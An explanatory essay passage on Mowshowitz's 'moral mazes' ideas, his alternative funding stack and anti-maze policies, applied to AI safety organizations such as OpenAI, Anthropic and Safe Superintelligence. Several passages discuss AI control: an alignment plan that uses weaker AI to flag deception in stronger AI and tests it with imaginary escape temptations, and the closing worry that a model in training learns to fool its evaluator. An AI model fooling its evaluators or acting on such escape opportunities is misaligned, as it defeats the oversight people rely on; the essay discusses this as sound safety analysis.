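In *Create a Full Alternative Stack*, Mowshowitz proposes that one very rich person or organization offer a contract to chosen people and companies. Recipients would stop dealing with mazes and competing for credentials and prestige, and would tolerate no maze behavior among their staff. They would also agree not to seek outside money or do anything just to look successful to outsiders.

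In return, the funder pays for everything. It judges people by their work and how they go about it, and it promises fair terms even though they have given up their other options. Newcomers get a chance to prove themselves. After that they have something like tenure, with financial security for themselves and their families, even if their work produces less than everyone hoped. They keep this position as long as they act with integrity and spend responsibly.

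Mowshowitz's model for funding individuals is the MacArthur grant, then worth $625,000, but with recipients chosen more for integrity and less for creativity. He thinks real security over a lifetime takes about ten times as much. At that rate, supporting 100 people would cost more than $600 million, not counting equipment or staff.

For companies, he borrows a funding model from biotechnology, where investors often fund an unproven drug in stages. The two sides agree on milestones and amounts in advance, and the company receives the next payment each time it meets a milestone. It doesn't need to win over new investors between stages unless it is about to fail. Mowshowitz adds that a successful company may not sell itself to a large firm or go public, and must stay in its founders' private hands. Venture investors usually get their money back through a sale or public offering, so the funder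 would have to rely on a share of the profits or treat the money as a gift, and the essay doesn't specify which.

The complete stack would supply everything its members need, in a place of its own. A smaller version might support one cause or a few companies, and Mowshowitz thinks that would still be extremely valuable.

The hardest part is judging merit. If the funder publishes clear criteria, people will learn to meet them without doing good work, and some will commit fraud. If it relies on judgment, outsiders can't check its decisions, and it may fund whatever makes it feel good, which is even easier to exploit. Milestones help where results show fairly clearly whether something works, as in a drug trial. In fields like education or social research, milestones stop measuring merit well once they become targets, as Goodhart's law predicts.

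Judging well takes detailed knowledge of each person's work, so Mowshowitz wants the operation to stay fairly small. But a small operation can't supply everything its members need. He suggests building one part, hoping others build the rest, and buying from outside until then. He concedes this will be very difficult.

The contract also shifts the gamble from one founder to one funder. Recipients who have cut themselves off from other funders depend on a patron who may die, lose the money or lose interest. Mowshowitz insists that the funder must keep its promises, but a recipient would be wiser to ask for several years' money in advance. Even an honest funder distorts the relationships around it. In the last essay of the sequence, Mowshowitz calls being a source of money "a huge unsolved problem", because people can never be sure whether someone is after the funds.

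### Changing the conditions outside

Before describing the stack, Mowshowitz listed nine things that might weaken mazes across society without being obviously catastrophic. Some are political, and he said he was neither endorsing nor rejecting those except where he stated otherwise.

Two of the nine proposals concern knowledge and status. Many people spend years preparing for a career in a maze without knowing what it will be like. If they knew, they would demand more pay or go elsewhere, and mazes would find it harder to recruit. If people admired honest work more and clever ways of extracting money less, ambitious people would have less reason to pursue the latter. Mowshowitz warns that publicity could backfire, because once everybody knows that supporting mazes is how people get ahead, some will fight back but others will take it as permission to support them too.

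Mowshowitz suggests paying a little extra at a local shop that helps a customer choose, rather than taking its help and then buying the same thing online for half a percent less. Large sellers are also expert at steering customers towards the easy choice, so he thinks people should lean slightly against it. But one customer's loyalty barely affects a large company, and most people will reasonably leave the sacrifice to somebody else. Demands for safety also work against newcomers, because people expect a new product to be at least as safe as existing ones in every respect but accept old dangers they would never approve today, such as cars in New York City. Buyers and managers also want to avoid blame, and few people get blamed for choosing an established name.

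The largest group, with four proposals, would end subsidies and reduce legal burdens:

- **Subsidies.** Cities and states compete to attract large employers with public money, which gives those employers an edge over smaller rivals. Governments also rescue firms that are too big to fail. Lenders and business partners know this and prefer such firms even in good times.
- **Regulation.** Established firms have the money and expertise to shape the rules that govern them. Even a neutral rule can favor size. If every retailer must pay a flat $30,000, a chain with three shops pays $10,000 per shop and an independent shop pays the full amount. Mowshowitz would start by cutting occupational licensing.
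- **Lawsuits.** American courts tend to protect people who did what is usually done, and leave anyone who tried something else at the mercy of a jury. Opposing lawyers can also obtain internal records, which gives managers a respectable reason not to keep any.
- **Health insurance.** Individuals and small businesses in the United States pay more for cover than large employers do, which keeps people in jobs they would otherwise leave.

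Ending rescues fits Mowshowitz's theory best, because he thinks maze levels fall mainly when new organizations replace failed ones. Limiting subsidies has a precedent. One reader said that European Union rules had made it harder for cities and countries to offer investors money, and called the process bureaucratic but a huge improvement. The proposal on lawsuits is harder to judge. Mowshowitz cites a column by the financial writer Matt Levine about engineers whose blunt emails later embarrass their company. A reader objected that the column defended exaggeration. If engineers overstate every problem to get attention, they can hardly complain when outsiders believe them, and each warning will have to be more dramatic than the last. Keeping records private would protect honest engineers, but it would also help a maze hide its actions.

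His last proposal is to break up large companies by force. He thinks this might be better than nothing, but wants governments to stop subsidizing size first. He compares breaking companies up while still subsidizing size to paying farmers to make corn syrup and then paying marketers to talk people out of eating it. He calls government "the biggest maze of all", and expects that if officials choose which firms survive, firms will put their effort into politics. In his view, American politicians were already going after Amazon and Google, which had created a great deal of value, because the two were new and lacked connections. A reader replied that both were well connected.

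Mowshowitz opposes a heavy wealth tax because founders would have to sell the shares that give them control. Michael Vassar, who helped him with the sequence, suggested taxing only wealth that people can easily sell, to encourage companies to stay private. Mowshowitz thought this would destroy a lot of value and lead people to disguise what they owned. He wants any rule to follow a simple formula with no exceptions. If ending subsidies were not enough, he might consider a tax on large organizations that rises with size and applies only after a minimum age, once the founder no longer has control.

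That tax would avoid naming specific companies, but the founder exemption is a weakness. The exemption would reward founders for keeping control in the years when, according to Cremers and colleagues, dual-class companies have usually begun to trade at a discount. A founder with 10 percent of the shares and most of the votes would presumably qualify, so companies would have an incentive to keep a founder nominally in charge. A tax based only on size and age would be harder to avoid.

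### What became of the proposals

The sequence ended with a long list of next steps, including case studies of Boeing and Apple, career advice for avoiding mazes, and a more detailed plan for the stack. About two years later, in LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2020, Mowshowitz wrote that "basically none of those paths forward were taken", by him or anyone else. He still thought many were good ideas and hoped to return to some after the Covid pandemic.

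One reader later named New Science, a research nonprofit, and the 1517 Fund, a venture capital firm, as the opposite of mazedom, but gave no details. No one in the discussion identified a funder that had offered the whole contract.

Mowshowitz's list of solutions was much shorter by December 2023, when he said in the Clearer Thinking interview that he had found only two: replacing failing organizations periodically, or staying small enough that everyone is still in touch with the actual work. He put the limit at two layers of people, or three at most. Three layers make an organization of 43 people if six report to each manager, or 157 if twelve do.

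## Applying the advice to AI safety organizations

Mowshowitz wrote his sequence about large organizations in general, and most of its application to AI companies has been by other people. When he spoke to Clearer Thinking in 2023, he discussed mazes and AI separately and didn't call any AI company a maze. In *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he discussed leadership, safety culture and the departures from OpenAI's safety team. In June 2025 he agreed with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta's $100 million signing bonuses would attract the wrong people and give Meta a bad culture. That view is close to his advice on hiring, but it isn't a systematic account of AI companies as mazes.

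In *Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, Arnold says he thinks most groups working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, need to avoid becoming mazes. He accepts that a large organization is sometimes right for doing something fairly simple on a large scale. But nobody is sure what counts as progress on alignment, whereas it is easy to tell whether a widget works. Work that helps with alignment may also make AI more capable and bring the danger closer. Managers in such a group could start doing whatever looks good without a drop in sales to reveal it.

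Harmful projects may also be hard to stop. Arnold asks readers to imagine that the tool he kept building at Spotify had been a research program that sped up dangerous AI, in a company whose whole culture discouraged anyone from saying so. A former middle manager at Google found the Spotify story the most convincing of Arnold's examples. The problem he had seen was more that managers wouldn't help the business when doing so would hurt them personally than that they harmed it to get ahead. A research manager who ought to recommend closing his own project is in the same position.

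Staying small doesn't guarantee plain speech, as two of Arnold's other anecdotes from groups close to this field suggest. An alignment researcher joined a new organization and found that asking "why do you believe that?" came across as aggressive, a problem Arnold doubts middle management caused. At an effective altruism group, the office manager asked colleagues to raise problems with him privately so that his own manager wouldn't see them. He needed only one boss above him to do this, and the group took several months to let him go.

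### A plan that depends on being able to stop

Arnold (2023), in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, applied the argument to a plan he had heard from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. OpenAI's alignment plan at the time was similar. Mowshowitz linked to the essay four days later in his newsletter, *AI #4*.

The plan uses weaker AI to help align stronger AI. Developers first build research assistants that are too weak to be dangerous and use them to find better alignment techniques. They use other AI systems to study how the assistants work and to flag signs of deception or long-term planning. They also test the assistants with imaginary temptations, such as a scene in which a human captor has turned away and left car keys and a gun within reach. If everything looks safe, they build a slightly more capable generation and repeat the process.

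Most of the debate had been about whether this could work technically. Arnold assumed that it could, and looked at a part of the plan people usually leave unstated. The organization must use its techniques every time and stop if the next generation would be too dangerous. At each step, an indefinite pause has to be "a real, live possibility". Everyone with power, including engineers who could take their ideas to a competitor, has to treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. Arnold thinks that without this, the plan amounts to building very powerful AI and causing a catastrophe.

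A pause is awkward even for a manager who wants one. He can tell his staff to stop working, which demoralizes them. He can tell them to find something useful to do, but they may keep making AI more capable, now unsupervised. Or he can invent other work for them, which takes time he needs to think about the danger. Unless someone has explained in advance what will happen to them, they will worry about layoffs and press him not to pause. Those who disagree with the pause can leave and do the same work somewhere less careful.

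Arnold thought that people at AI companies ranked organizational problems among their top seven priorities and should rank them in the top three. He admitted that he might not be able to argue this persuasively, because his view rested on a decade of trying to change cultures. One reader thought even the top three was too low, because a company can have only one top priority and anything below it gets sacrificed when the two conflict. But a company that made organizational problems its top priority would probably never get started. If that reader is right, a company can't compete at the frontier and also be reliably ready to stop.

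Another reader hoped to see AI researchers gathered into larger, more bureaucratic and better monitored organizations that moved slowly. A maze is bureaucratic but not necessarily cautious. In Arnold's account, a company that has largely become a maze keeps producing things through inertia and becomes harder to steer. Such a company might take as many years to stop a dangerous project as to start a new one.

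### What high-reliability organizations do differently

A low maze level is not enough to make an organization safe. Arnold works at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong with a small team. An acquaintance once told him that it was the kind of organization he would trust to develop AI. Arnold replied that it wasn't a high-reliability organization, meaning one built to avoid rare catastrophic failures, such as a nuclear plant, an airport or a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier. The team works fast and sometimes breaks things. It once broke the site's front page on Petrov Day, which commemorates a Soviet officer who helped avert a nuclear war. That was embarrassing but harmless, and Arnold thinks speed is a reasonable choice for a website. But he says Lightcone would have to change its culture significantly if it decided to build powerful AI.

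Mowshowitz's advice may not always be necessary either. An aircraft carrier has a long chain of command, and Arnold notes that 18-year-olds with six months of training do much of the work. That is nearly the reverse of Mowshowitz's advice on layers and hiring. But carriers share one of his concerns. According to a summary Arnold posted of *Managing the Unexpected*, a book on these organizations, they let whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do, regardless of rank. A tall hierarchy does less damage if people defer to expertise in an emergency.

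Mowshowitz distrusts formal controls, whereas high-reliability organizations depend on them. Biological laboratories show that controls can also fail. One reader's wife worked in a high-security lab with the virus that causes Covid-19. Staff wore pressurized suits and could enter only after about a month of safety training and passing an exam. Even so, they ignored warnings to replace filters and batteries, and stayed all night without proper sleep to finish experiments. The reader thought they had grown overconfident because nothing bad had happened yet. People in the field told Arnold that some rules are too strict, such as washing for a full 15 minutes after a spill on the hands, so staff assume the rules exist to protect the institution from blame. He suggests separating the rules that matter from the rest.

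A company can also have people who don't build the product check it. One reader compared AI companies to makers of computer chips and self-driving cars, where a mistake can cost billions of dollars. These firms often have a separate testing team, sometimes larger than the design team, and reward it for finding as many important bugs as it can. Such a team would give safety staff a concrete goal, which Mowshowitz would probably like. But it would also add people, managers and a boundary between departments, and somebody would still have to judge which bugs are important.

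The two approaches come closest to direct conflict over dismissal. Mowshowitz wants leaders to fire anyone who sets out to deceive. High-reliability organizations want staff to report their own mistakes and near misses, and they don't punish failures that result from acceptable behavior. A company can in principle do both by protecting honest error and punishing lies, but an engineer who skipped a test and noticed a week later may fear that the delay will look like a cover-up. A harsher penalty for deception gives him more reason to stay quiet. A company could reduce the problem by promising not to punish anyone who reports a mistake before somebody else finds it, and by reserving automatic dismissal for falsified results and retaliation against people who report problems.

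Changing a large organization this way is slow. Arnold cites Genesis Health System, a group of five Iowa hospitals, which reported that its rate of serious safety events fell over eight years of changes to management and culture. He wasn't sure what the measure meant or whether to believe the claims of improvement he found in healthcare. Such changes are also easier in hospitals, because staff can see when a patient is harmed and nobody wants that to happen. A company that began an eight-year program the day Arnold published his essay would be less than halfway through it at the end of 2026.

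Several of these examples also depend on outside pressure. One reader predicted that government regulation would be behind almost any company's strong culture of managing risk. Mowshowitz generally wants fewer regulations. Arnold thinks even the best regulations he can imagine wouldn't be enough for building advanced AI safely, so he would still want a company to have the right culture.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

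Arnold advised new AI companies to stay small until they had a good culture and a plan for keeping it as they grew. In March 2025 he revealed that he had written both essays partly to slow Anthropic's growth. It hadn't worked. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* reports that Anthropic had about 2,500 employees in late 2025, up from a few hundred two years earlier. If "a few hundred" means 400, more than four in five employees had been there for less than two years. If Mowshowitz is right that organizations should grow slowly, growth this fast is likely to cause trouble.

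To keep 2,500 people within Mowshowitz's limit of three layers, each manager would need about 50 direct reports. Even with 12 reports per manager, the company would need five layers. By contrast, Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two colleagues in June 2024, had only about 20 employees in early 2025 and could easily fit them into two or three layers. OpenAI already had about 770 employees in November 2023, so it was past Mowshowitz's limit well before its later growth. These figures show only how much opportunity each company offers for mazedom, not how its managers win promotion.

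Founders led all three companies in 2025, which in Mowshowitz's theory should slow mazedom as long as they resist it. Arnold wrote that he had been pleasantly surprised by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who seemed to run the company according to his own understanding of AI. But Arnold expected the ordinary work of running a successful company to take up most of Amodei's attention. A founder whose company belongs to a larger one may have less influence. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (July 2026) cited one critic who said that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google's AI division DeepMind, lacked the consistent internal presence that Altman and Amodei seemed to have. Google disputed that low morale was hurting its models, and said fewer of its AI staff were leaving than a year earlier. Neither side's evidence establishes how much of a maze Google is,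 because people who have adapted to a maze may be happy to stay.

Readers of an earlier discussion on LessWrong thought it was probably slightly better for AI safety if founders stayed in charge longer. But one added that if powerful AI arrives through a long series of small changes to existing products, middle managers will make most of the important decisions, and the founder's views will matter less.

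**Ownership and outside checks.** Founder control also makes a reckless founder harder to stop, so AI companies have tried to limit it. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the formal power to remove Altman and used it in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Their stake gave them a reason to oppose anything that might break up the company, though loyalty and anger at the board surely mattered too. Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and can choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. The trust would face the same difficulty as OpenAI's board if it tried to overrule the chief executive, because the staff could still walk out.

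Skin in the game, which Mowshowitz recommends, can work against safety. Shares give employees a stake in the company's growth, while most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. A critic of Anthropic pointed out that even the people who assess its risks own a lot of equity, and that a pause of months or years could destroy the company. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $1 million by recommending a pause that cut their value by a fifth. A company could pay its risk assessors mainly in cash, but they would earn less than their colleagues whenever the company did well, and good ones would be harder to recruit.

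**Funding.** Training the most capable models takes far more money than Mowshowitz's funding proposals involve. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, and Dubach puts its commitments for computing power through 2028 at about $78 billion, more than 100 times the cost of supporting 100 people through Mowshowitz's full alternative stack. Few funders that large are likely to be free of mazes. Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, showed that a company can raise a lot of capital without hiring many people. But its investors expect a return, and it will have to convince them again if it needs more money to train larger models.

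**Product pressure.** The founders of Safe Superintelligence promised to avoid product cycles and short-term commercial pressure, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models to the public. The theory doesn't clearly favor either approach. Customers give a company the honest feedback that mazes lack, but mostly about whether a model is useful, not whether its successor will be safe. At a company with products, a sales manager can point to revenue, while a safety manager usually has nothing comparable to show. A company without products avoids this competition between sales and safety managers, but it has fewer outsiders to tell it when its research isn't making progress.

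In a 2025 essay, Arnold argued that aligning AI far more intelligent than people takes extreme precision about concepts that philosophers have disputed for thousands of years, and that Anthropic's research culture seemed averse to such work. He thought the work might require a pause of ten years or more, and that even a 15 percent chance of needing one made Anthropic's strategy look crazy. He later conceded that this reasoning, as he had stated it, wasn't very persuasive. An Anthropic employee he had spoken to put the chance at about 5 percent.

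Another AI safety researcher guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-run one-year pause would cut the risk from about 40 percent to 20 percent. He also doubted that Anthropic would have much of a lead when the time came, and thought it mattered more whether the company assigned its safety researchers to the right problems. A maze would also do this badly, since its managers would choose problems that made them look good.

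People also disagreed about whether Anthropic would really stop. The critic who raised the question of equity noted that the company's safety policy at the time let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had already passed the same danger threshold without them. Someone who had talked to its engineers thought most of them took the risk of catastrophe seriously and would happily stop if the leadership told them to. That is reassuring about the staff, but it leaves the decision with a few leaders. A case where a safety manager delayed a profitable release and was later promoted would be a better sign than headcount or stated attitudes.

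### Whether AI agents will remove the layers

If AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) can do the work of many employees, organizations can stay small much more easily. Anthropic sells such agents, yet its own headcount multiplied in the two years to late 2025. Its work was also growing quickly, so it might have hired even more people without the agents.

The evidence on managers is also hard to separate from ordinary cost-cutting. Fortune reported in April 2026 that companies had spent three years cutting middle management, and described AI as both the cause of the change and the justification for it. A firm that wanted to save money anyway can say that AI made the managers unnecessary. The research on shared work software is more careful, but it covers tools that help people coordinate, not agents that act on their own.

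One manager explained on LessWrong how AI might remove a layer of management. He thought a person can supervise about 12 people directly, but only about six other managers, because coordinating teams takes so many meetings. If AI handled much of that communication, a director might manage 12 teams. With his original limits, a firm with 1,296 workers needs 108 team managers, 18 directors, three executives and a head. If everyone above the teams can manage 12 people instead of six, the firm needs only nine directors, who all report to the head. This removes only 12 of the 130 managers, but it eliminates a whole level, and every manager below the head then either supervises workers directly or reports to the head.

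That only helps if the information AI passes upward is accurate. *Recursive Middle Manager Hell: AI Edition*, a short post from May 2023 by another LessWrong user, conjectures that automation could create problems like those in Arnold's model. Suppose one AI agent writes code, a second summarizes the work and a third judges it from the summary. The third agent, like Arnold's upper manager, has only rough proxies to judge by. One reader thought these problems would differ so much from those of human managers that people should study them afresh.

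Mowshowitz raised a similar worry about AI training in his Clearer Thinking interview, without mentioning mazes. Some researchers hope to use each generation of AI to evaluate a slightly more capable one, because judging an answer is usually easier than producing it. He objected that a system in training learns whatever earns good feedback, which can include fooling the evaluator. A company that relied on such a chain of evaluators could have only two layers of people and still face Goodhart's law at every step between its staff and its most capable model.
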